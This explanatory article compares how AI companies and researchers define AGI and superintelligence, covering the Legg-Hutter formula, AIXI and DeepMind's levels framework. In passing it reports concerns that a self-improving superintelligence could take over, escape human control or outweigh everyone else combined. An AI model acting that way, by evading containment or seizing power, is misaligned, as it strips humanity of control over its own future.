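# "God-like" superintelligence as the stated goal of AI companies: whether it is a coherent target, and how it differs from claims about present AI

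## What the companies say they are building

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human beings at nearly all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have roughly human ability across most of those tasks, though the term's exact meaning is disputed. For decades both ideas were confined to science fiction and a few speculative papers, but over the past ten years or so some very rich companies have made them their declared aims. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are called frontier labs because they train AI models at or near the front of the field. Each has described a machine that would match or surpass people, and several of their leaders expect it within a few years. Some writers, most of them alarmed, call that machine "god-like".

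The companies' statements about building superintelligence concern a future machine. They differ from claims that a named system can do a named task, which other people can check today. The companies often mix the two, so the exact wording and date of each statement matter.

### Where the words came from

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". People now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement.

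The term "AGI" came later, from a different group. Musser recounted its history in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2026. In the 1990s AI was in one of its periodic slumps, and the researcher Ben Goertzel remembers that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". He and a few others thought the field had lost its ambition, and around 2000 they began to organize around the idea that became known as AGI. They saw it as a stage in AI's development and fully expected machines to surpass people. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Another member of the group, Shane Legg, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company four years later, and Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division.

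The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard definition in his 2014 book of that name, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. His "virtually every" is slightly weaker than Good's "all", and neither man specified how large a gap he meant by "greatly" (Bostrom) or "far" (Good). Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, credits the book with spreading the idea that such systems might one day take over the world and destroy humanity.

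The religious comparison reached a wide public in April 2023 through a *Financial Times* essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*. Hogarth proposed calling AGI "God-like AI" because he thought a three-letter acronym failed to convey its enormity. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it, and he said that nobody had built one yet.

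Bostrom's definition concerns only ability, whereas Hogarth's also requires independence from human supervision and power over the physical and social world. A machine might have the ability but lack the power, for instance if it only answered questions and its owners ignored the answers. Hogarth also began his essay by treating AGI and God-like AI as the same thing. He later acknowledged that much of the disagreement over regulation depends on whether AGI, when it comes, is God-like or "merely" at human level, which implies that the two could differ.

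### OpenAI, from AGI to superintelligence

At first, OpenAI's founders used neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". Their December 2015 announcement referred to "human-level AI", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* points out. AGI became the company's official goal with its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The standard is work that someone will pay for. A system could meet this definition while failing at many jobs, but not if it needed a person to operate it. The Charter uses the word "AGI" twelve times and does not use "superintelligence".

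OpenAI has also used a looser definition of AGI, which its *About* page gave in 2024 as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet this definition without meeting the Charter's. For example, a model that out-reasoned most people in conversation but could not run a project alone for a month would be smarter than they are in some ordinary sense, but would do little of the economy's work.

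OpenAI began using the term "superintelligence" officially in May 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, signed by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They defined it as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as a giant company does now. They also wrote that superintelligence would have "power beyond any technology yet created". That comes close to Hogarth's description, published a month earlier, though they compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology rather than to a god.

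In January 2025 Altman, the chief executive, wrote on his blog that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported that the company was starting to turn its attention to superintelligence. In his post, Altman called the new aim superintelligence "in the true sense of the word" and wrote that with it "we can do anything else". He described its possible benefits, mainly faster science and greater abundance, but did not define it.

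Altman's later statements give or hint at several conflicting definitions of superintelligence. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, he said that early forms of it could emerge within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). He thought that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. Because this prediction is about total capacity, enough copies of a merely competent model could make it true even if no single system surpassed an able person.

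In April 2026 the company set a different test in a policy report. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026) summarises the test as requiring superintelligent systems to outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. This test gets harder as AI tools improve, because the people using them also become more capable.

Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the old mission, "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity", but the word AGI appears only one other time in the document. Superintelligence appears once, as something a handful of companies might use and control to everyone else's detriment. OpenAI wants to give as many people as possible "truly general AI", a third term that Altman does not define. In *OpenAI redefines its mission*, heise online (2026) interpreted the change as a shift from a distant future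 to present questions of power.

The most recent statements, both from OpenAI, are in tension. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked the labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Two days later, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported Altman's forecast that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Taken literally, this means the models would be smarter than every human being, which would already make them superintelligent on a loose reading of the word.

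### The other companies

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which announced that its one goal and one product was a safe superintelligence. Salim notes that Sutskever and his team had raised a billion dollars by that October.

In June 2025, Meta put its AI projects under a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight". A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he offered as evidence that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slowly but undeniably. This has the form of a capability claim, but he named no system, task or measurement that an outsider could check. He also did not define superintelligence, which Fortune (2025), covering the launch, called "a vague term".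 Meta planned to give everyone a personal superintelligence that would help them reach goals, make things and be better friends.

Zuckerberg's current account, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), describes an agent that works around the clock for its owner. His own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Osmonbekov (2026) called this "a more domestic vision" than the work agents of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg also expects superintelligence to invent drugs and make most of the world's software verifiably secure, and he writes of a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence". In those two phrases the term means something like "far better than people at this one job", a much narrower meaning than Bostrom's, which covers nearly all domains.

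The same essay contains Meta's objection to the god-like picture. Zuckerberg rejects the plan of perfecting a single benevolent superintelligence because, he argues, people's values conflict and no one system could serve them all. He wants billions of competing agents to check each other, as people and firms do. But he worries that a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He disagrees with Hogarth about how to avoid such a system, but hardly at all about whether one could exist.

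Microsoft announced its version on 6 November 2025. Its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI until shortly before then (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that AGI is often seen as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it. He says Microsoft instead wants "humanist superintelligence", which would consist of systems aimed at particular problems, mostly within one domain each, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He says it would not be "an unbounded and unlimited entity", and he rejects any "ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence". The phrase "humanist superintelligence" still headed Microsoft AI's home page in June 2026.

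Unlike Zuckerberg in 2025, Suleyman cites a result others can examine. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved 85% of the case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while human doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. He takes this as progress towards "medical superintelligence". This is strong evidence that a machine can beat doctors at written diagnostic puzzles, but it has little bearing on the other kind of superintelligence in his essay, which would keep improving until it surpassed people "across all conceivable activities" and which he says nobody yet knows how to contain.

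Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of either of the usual terms. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was still using "powerful AI" in 2026, when he suspected that it would arrive in much less than five years and be technically capable of most or all jobs. His colleague Ben Mann prefers the term "transformative AI". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the test he proposes for it, in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Transformative AI arrives when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

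Google DeepMind has kept closest to the older term, AGI. Fletcher and Khan quote its 2025 definition of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A superintelligence would also count as AGI under this definition, which sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum. According to Hogarth, DeepMind's founders wanted from the start to build something vastly more intelligent than any human.

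### Who says "god-like"

The people who call superintelligence "God-like" are mainly those who want the companies to stop or slow down. The term does not appear in OpenAI's Charter or its 2026 principles, Zuckerberg's two letters, or Suleyman's essay, and Amodei has warned against discussing practical technological goals in religious terms. The closest statement from a company leader is Altman's "we can do anything else", but he was describing what people could do with superintelligence.

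Some critics of the industry, by contrast, reject the phrase because they think it helps companies attract attention and capital. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, dismissed the dangerous, god-like machine as "hype" in its 2023 response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Gebru advised engineers to build well-scoped, well-defined systems and said, "Don't attempt to build a God." She and Hogarth both object to the project, but she thinks the ambition itself makes for unsafe engineering, while he fears that it may succeed.

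### Generality and level

Much of the confusion in these statements comes from using one word for both generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can attempt, and level, meaning how well it does them. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level but almost no generality. It multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster than any person alive, but it cannot suggest a title for a poem. The early chatbots that ran on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) had high generality and a low level. They could give some sort of answer to a request for a poem, a recipe or a summary of a contract, but it was often a poor one. Musser uses the same two examples to show that generality and level are independent, and reports that in recent usage generality has "fused" with superhuman ability.

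Separating the two terms makes it easier to see how informed people can disagree about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about generality. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, looks for efficient learning, which neither term quite covers. He says a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its model Astra.

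The companies' definitions differ on both quantities, and also on the human beings who serve as the measure.

| Who and when | Term | Range of tasks | Level to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI | most economically valuable work | better than humans |
| OpenAI, 2023 | superintelligence | most domains | above experts, "dramatically" beyond AGI |
| Amodei of Anthropic, 2024 | powerful AI | most relevant fields | above a Nobel Prize winner |
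| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI | most cognitive tasks | at least equal to humans |
| Suleyman of Microsoft, 2025 | humanist superintelligence | chosen domains, such as medicine | expert or far above |
| Tiwari on OpenAI, 2026 | superintelligence | not given | above the smartest humans using AI |
| Meta, 2026 | personal superintelligence | whatever the owner wants | "beyond human capacity" |

"Better than humans" can mean several things. Fletcher and Khan point out that it could mean better than the best person at each task, better than a randomly chosen person, or better than the average of everybody, and that some writers seem to mean humanity as a whole. Most adults cannot translate Portuguese or read an X-ray, so a system might beat the average person at thousands of skills and lose to a specialist at every one of them. Fletcher and Khan also see the companies' definitions as political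 tools that draw attention to what each company is good at and put off awkward questions. They may be too suspicious about motive, but each definition does fit its company's business rather well, since OpenAI sells tools for work and Meta sells a presence in people's private lives.

### Four things that "coherent target" can mean

People who argue over whether superintelligence is a coherent target are often answering different questions. There are at least four such questions, and answering yes to one does not imply answering yes to the next.

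1. Does the phrase mean one thing? In the companies' usage it plainly does not. This is the mildest sort of incoherence, because a company could cure it by choosing a definition and keeping to it. Some researchers think that an exact one is already available in the Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical measure of performance over all computable tasks.

2. Could such a thing exist? A phrase can be perfectly clear and describe nothing possible, as "the largest prime number" does. Those who regard general intelligence as a confused idea are mostly pressing this point, and so are those who accept very capable machines but doubt that ability on such a scale would bring god-like power.

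3. Could anyone tell when it was reached? For this the term needs an operational definition, one that says which test or measurement would settle the matter. Mann's hiring test is an attempt at one. OpenAI proposes to track progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. That ranks models against each other. How far a given score puts a model above a person is much harder to say.

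4. Does aiming at it tell researchers or lawmakers what to do next? A goal can pass the other three tests and still fail here. Curing every disease is a clear enough aim, and anyone would notice success, but it does not tell a biologist which experiment to run on Monday. A vague goal, for its part, can sometimes pull people together, as the AGI banner did for Goertzel's circle when hardly anyone else would fund or publish them. Lawmakers need more than a banner, because an inspector has to be able to apply the rule to a particular model on a particular day. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 for limits on superintelligence does not yet allow that: as Constantin notes, it leaves open where the first limit should sit and who would check that the labs obeyed it.

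## The case that superintelligence can be defined exactly

The companies' loose definitions would matter less if a precise one already existed. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published one in 2007, three years before Legg co-founded DeepMind. Their formula assigns a single number to any agent, whether a fly, a person, a chess program or a machine that nobody has built. The number has a maximum, and Hutter had already described the agent that would reach it. Both men also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June that uses the formula to support a working definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI). The report is probably the best case anyone has made that "superintelligence" refers to something definite.

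### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions of intelligence that psychologists and other experts had proposed, and reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this wording as among the closest researchers have come to a consensus. Legg and Hutter then expressed each part of the definition mathematically.

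An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. On each turn the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the way the coins land is the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess. Chess, an exam or a day's work can be described in the same way, because the rewards can follow any rule a computer could carry out.

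The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of signals.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
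- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect over its whole life in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score: the agent's performance in every environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up.

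Some weighting is unavoidable, since E contains infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose theirs to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that when several explanations fit the evidence one should prefer the simplest. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for this particular formula. That is a fair complaint, because the mathematics does not show that the world is simple. But a critic who drops the razor has to propose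 some other weighting and defend that. (The unequal weights are also Legg and Hutter's answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages in which all environments count the same.)

The formula ranks simple agents roughly as we would hope. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter show that it scores below a crude learner that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. An agent that remembers its last two moves beats the crude learner, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. An agent can raise its score by doing well at more tasks or by getting better at each, but great skill in one narrow field adds very little unless that field is simple to describe.

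### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter gives the name AIXI to the agent that maximises the score. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the weighted mixture of all environments. On each turn, AIXI follows these steps.

1. It takes every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, starting from the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. It adjusts the weights in the light of everything it has seen, so that hypotheses which predicted the signals badly fade away.
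3. For every action open to it, it works out the total future reward to expect, averaged over the surviving hypotheses, on the assumption that it will go on choosing well.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total, and begins again.

AIXI explores without built-in curiosity, because reducing its uncertainty can raise its later rewards. No agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, though others can still beat AIXI at particular tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since it would start with no knowledge of roads, while Google's driving software started with a great deal. Genewein and colleagues reply that AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison would first give it the same training data. Even then, a specialised method might beat it on a particular set of tests, but they say AIXI is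 bound to pull ahead eventually as the set widens towards all computable tasks.

No machine can be AIXI. To be sure of finding the shortest program for something, one would have to run all the shorter candidates, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. So K is not computable, and neither is a score or an agent that depends on its exact value. Some uncomputable quantities are still "limit computable", which means that a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and no finite amount of calculation is certain to reveal the tie. A limit-computable version exists if the agent may fall short of the best by some small margin and the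 definition of value is revised, but nobody running it could tell when its guesses had become good.

This is less damaging than it sounds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that ordinary computable agents can come as close as one likes to the maximum score. The proof uses a huge table listing what AIXI would do in every situation for a long initial stretch, after which the remaining rewards hardly count. The table is finite, so a computer could store it in principle, although no procedure exists for filling it in. Legg and Hutter were happy to call such a machine intelligent, since they cared only about how well an agent performs, not how it does so. Machines arbitrarily close to perfect intelligence are therefore possible in the formal sense, but the proof doesn't help anyone build one.

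Legg and Hutter also argue that a definition of intelligence doesn't have to be a test for it. They compare intelligence to randomness. On the standard mathematical definition, a sequence of digits is random if it contains no regularity, and no finite set of checks can establish that. Statisticians check for many regularities and accept the remaining doubt. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

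Some researchers have tried to bring the definition closer to a usable test. The C-Test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, uses letter series like those in IQ tests, but with a complexity calculated for each one. The series a, d, g, j, for example, has complexity 9 and continues with m. The complexity measure is computable because it counts a program's running time as well as its length. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter object that the test only requires spotting patterns, whereas an agent in the world has to act. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness set out to approximate the full score. They argued that without a more precise definition, the field would lack reliable ways to measure its progress. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test for "supraintelligence"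 that uses language models as its reference.

An ideal that nobody can build may still guide research. Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner, and that training a language model to predict enormous amounts of text can count as a rough, resource-limited approximation of the predictor. Engineers would then need to add the planning. They see this as some reason to think present methods could go a long way, though they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also concede that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but does not provide a method for building a good one.

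### DeepMind's working definition

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three levels of machine intelligence. The lowest is AGI, by which they mean a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because existing models already are. The highest is "universal AI", their name for AIXI. ASI lies between the two, and has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks "of human interest and activity". They explicitly exclude from ASI systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which surpassed people at Go and at predicting protein shapes but could do nothing else.

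They then say that an ASI must at least reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, available in 2010. It must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would take a year at most. Because ASI is general by definition, it must be able to do this on virtually any problem that people care about.

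The group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. At twenty thousand people, the low end of "tens of thousands", ten years comes to two hundred thousand years of expert labour on one task. Genewein and colleagues set the standard this high partly to avoid an argument about what counts as one system. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing all of them with one person would be odd. The researchers accept that a system that only matched experts on a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, but for their purposes they place it between AGI and ASI.

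OpenAI's test of April 2026 lets people use the latest AI, so its bar rises as AI improves. In the extreme case, people could build an ASI, have it solve the problem, and so match the system being tested. Limiting them to the technology of 2010, before the current boom in machine learning, avoids this because ten years would not be enough for them to build an ASI.

Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They reject it for two reasons. It might be much harder to meet, since people assisted by AI could go on contributing long after the AI had overtaken any unaided organisation. It also encourages the mistaken view that people would be obsolete once they could add nothing to the machine's thinking, when somebody would still have to use it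 to produce results that human beings find worthwhile.

This definition is much more specific than anything in the companies' announcements. It includes a comparison group, a set of tools, a time limit and a rough breadth of tasks. "Tens of thousands" and "virtually all" are still imprecise, but Genewein and colleagues do not think they need to be sharper. They argue that intelligence under the Legg-Hutter score is a matter of degree, so it is enough that ASI scores significantly higher than AGI. Similarly, we can know that 40 degrees is hotter than 15 without fixing the temperature at which a day becomes hot.

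The formula supplies a scale, but the positions of AGI and ASI on it are unknown, because both are defined relative to people and nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. A score also would not show what an agent can do. Genewein and colleagues note that two agents with similar scores, short of the maximum, may be good at quite different things.

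### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

A more serious difficulty is the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure the length of programs. The machine can be thought of as a programming language. A task that takes one line in one language may take twenty in another, so each language gives the environments different weights.

The choice of language hardly matters for many purposes. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other with the help of a translator, so changing the language changes K by at most the translator's length. A few hundred bits make little difference when the program is a million bits long. But K is an exponent in the Legg-Hutter formula, so adding or removing a fixed number of bits changes a weight by a fixed factor, which can be enough to change which agent scores higher.

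Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets nearly all its reward in A, while a generalist does moderately well in all three. On another machine, A's shortest program is three bits long and C's is one, so A and C swap weights.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
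|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The specialist is more intelligent than the generalist on the first machine but far less intelligent on the second. Neither agent changed, and a difference of two bits in the length of two programs was enough to reverse their ranking.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change like this, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". But in 2015 he and Jan Leike proved that the choice of reference machine can matter enormously, even for AIXI.

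Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a policy chosen in advance. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it never gets any reward again, a condition they call hell. An AIXI that starts with these weights will follow the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never discovers that doing so would not have ended its rewards. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The chosen policy can be very stupid, so an AIXI built on this machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary machine.

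The same trick works on the Legg-Hutter measure itself. Suppose nearly all the weight goes to an environment where the first action a normal AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever, and every other action leads to maximum reward forever. That AIXI then scores almost zero, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to one. For any computable policy, there is a universal Turing machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, and Leike and Hutter observe that this includes the policy of doing nothing. The measure can also lose its middle range. If 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment where the first action decides between maximum and zero reward forever, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

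The obvious defence is that nobody would choose such perverse machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, and their results do not show that two sensible machines would disagree much about a very capable agent. Legg and Hutter's 2007 expectation may well be right. But no one has managed to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller looked for a preferred set of machines by working out how easily each could simulate the others, and found that the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the rule would not exclude much. If the dogmatic machine's AIXI is to obey a given policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator that runs ordinary programs on that machine needs only ten bits. The translator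 in the other direction can also be short when the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues more broadly that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective, because how well a program performs in the world also depends on what interprets it. That seems right about the formula. Naming a reference machine makes it exact, and any programming language would do, but the choice of language still lacks a justification that is independent of which agents one hoped would rank highest.

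### Whether the tasks of human interest can settle it

Genewein and colleagues know these results, and they say their use of the score is "not literal". They use it to show where judging intelligence on wider and wider classes of tasks leads, and they do not propose to calculate it for any system. This largely answers the objection about reference machines, because nobody computes a ranking that could be wrong, but it also gives up most of the exactness. The formula still offers a picture of intelligence as a quantity with many degrees and a ceiling far above the human level, though that picture depends on the assumption that the weights are reasonable.

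Weights would be unnecessary if one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because it would then score higher on every reference machine, perverse or not. In the example above, a third system with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.8 would beat both rivals under either set of weights, scoring 0.8 under the first and 0.725 under the second. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first agent forever from that point and gives the second nothing. So no machine, including AIXI, could match people at every computable task and surpass them at some.

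The theorem makes the restriction to tasks of human interest more important than it first appears. Genewein and colleagues offer it as a concession to readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, but the phrase is already in their definition of ASI. The restriction excludes environments built to punish one particular agent, since people do not care about those. A machine could then be better than any human organisation at every remaining task, in which case the reference machine would not matter. If it were better at virtually every task, the result would still hold under any weighting that did not put most of the weight on the exceptions.

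Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that strictly limiting the tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The limit is also unclear, because "current and future human interest" is not a mathematical term and future interests are hard to predict. Nobody in 1900 would have listed the design of computer chips. In 2007, Legg and Hutter sharply criticized this kind of gap in other proposals. They called one, which would have scored machines on a broad range of tasks and games, incomplete because it did not settle which tasks to use or how important each one was. They faulted another for leaving researchers to contribute tests to a common pool. They also wanted a measure independent of any culture or species, which a list of human interests cannot be.

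Some of the vagueness therefore returns, though less than in the companies' announcements. People who disagree about whether a task belongs on the list can still agree about whether the machine or the experts did it better. A machine that beat the tens of thousands of experts at medicine, engineering, law, mathematics and nearly everything else anyone proposed would be an ASI on any sensible list, just as a seven-foot man is tall by any sensible standard. The choice of list would matter only for a machine that was far ahead in some fields and behind in others.

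Genewein and colleagues also mention a softer option of keeping all the computable tasks but giving more weight to the relevant ones. They suggest that in practice this may mean collecting as much data as possible from "interesting sources" and training a system on it. Somebody then has to decide which sources are interesting. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) calls the choice of environments the critical decision that researchers have discussed too little, and recommends commercial supply environments that pay for themselves. OpenAI made a similar choice in its 2018 Charter when it settled on economically valuable work.

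## The case for levels, scores and milestones in place of one finish line

Genewein and colleagues can leave "virtually all" tasks a little vague because no machine yet meets their standard across anything close to that range. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that the term "AGI" worked well while every version of the idea was far off, but misleads people now that some versions have arrived. She would keep "superintelligence" for now and replace "AGI" with more specific descriptions. Other researchers have tried to break general intelligence into measurable parts.

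Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term caught on in the early 2000s, an AI program did one thing, such as reading zip codes, spotting card fraud or filtering spam, so "general" was enough to convey roughly what a speaker meant, and the details hardly mattered. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Toner points to serious people who declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

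AI capabilities are jagged, meaning that they are far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. Human abilities are more even. A person who can pass a law exam can nearly always remember this morning's meeting and learn a new filing system within a week. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met the various definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, a model may satisfy a definition based on knowledge years before it satisfies one based on learning. People who hold those two definitions will then disagree about whether AGI exists, even if they agree about everything the model can do.

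Toner admits that "superintelligence" is fuzzy too, but she thinks it can still indicate AI far beyond today's, as "AGI" did twenty years ago. She means conceptually far, and makes no claim about how many years it will take. The word may not keep this use for long. Meta already writes of a "superintelligent lawyer", and Altman expects OpenAI's next models to be the smartest thing known in the universe. Once companies can call their products superintelligent under some definition, the word will stop indicating AI far beyond today's, as "AGI" has.

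### DeepMind's levels

Eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, made the best-known attempt to divide AGI into levels, which they first circulated in 2023. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. Under these principles, a definition should judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how, and should count both generality and performance. It should leave out physical tasks but include the ability to learn and to know when to ask for help. A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if nobody has deployed it. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, and the definition should describe stages, like the levels of driving automation.

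Evaluators place a system on the path by comparing it, on each task, with adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a model's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This removes one ambiguity in "better than humans", because people who never learned a skill don't lower the standard. A general system's overall level is the highest one whose standard it meets on most tasks, although it may do much better on some.

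| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or slightly above an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2, Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
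| 5, Superhuman | above every human | AlphaFold | none (this would be ASI) |

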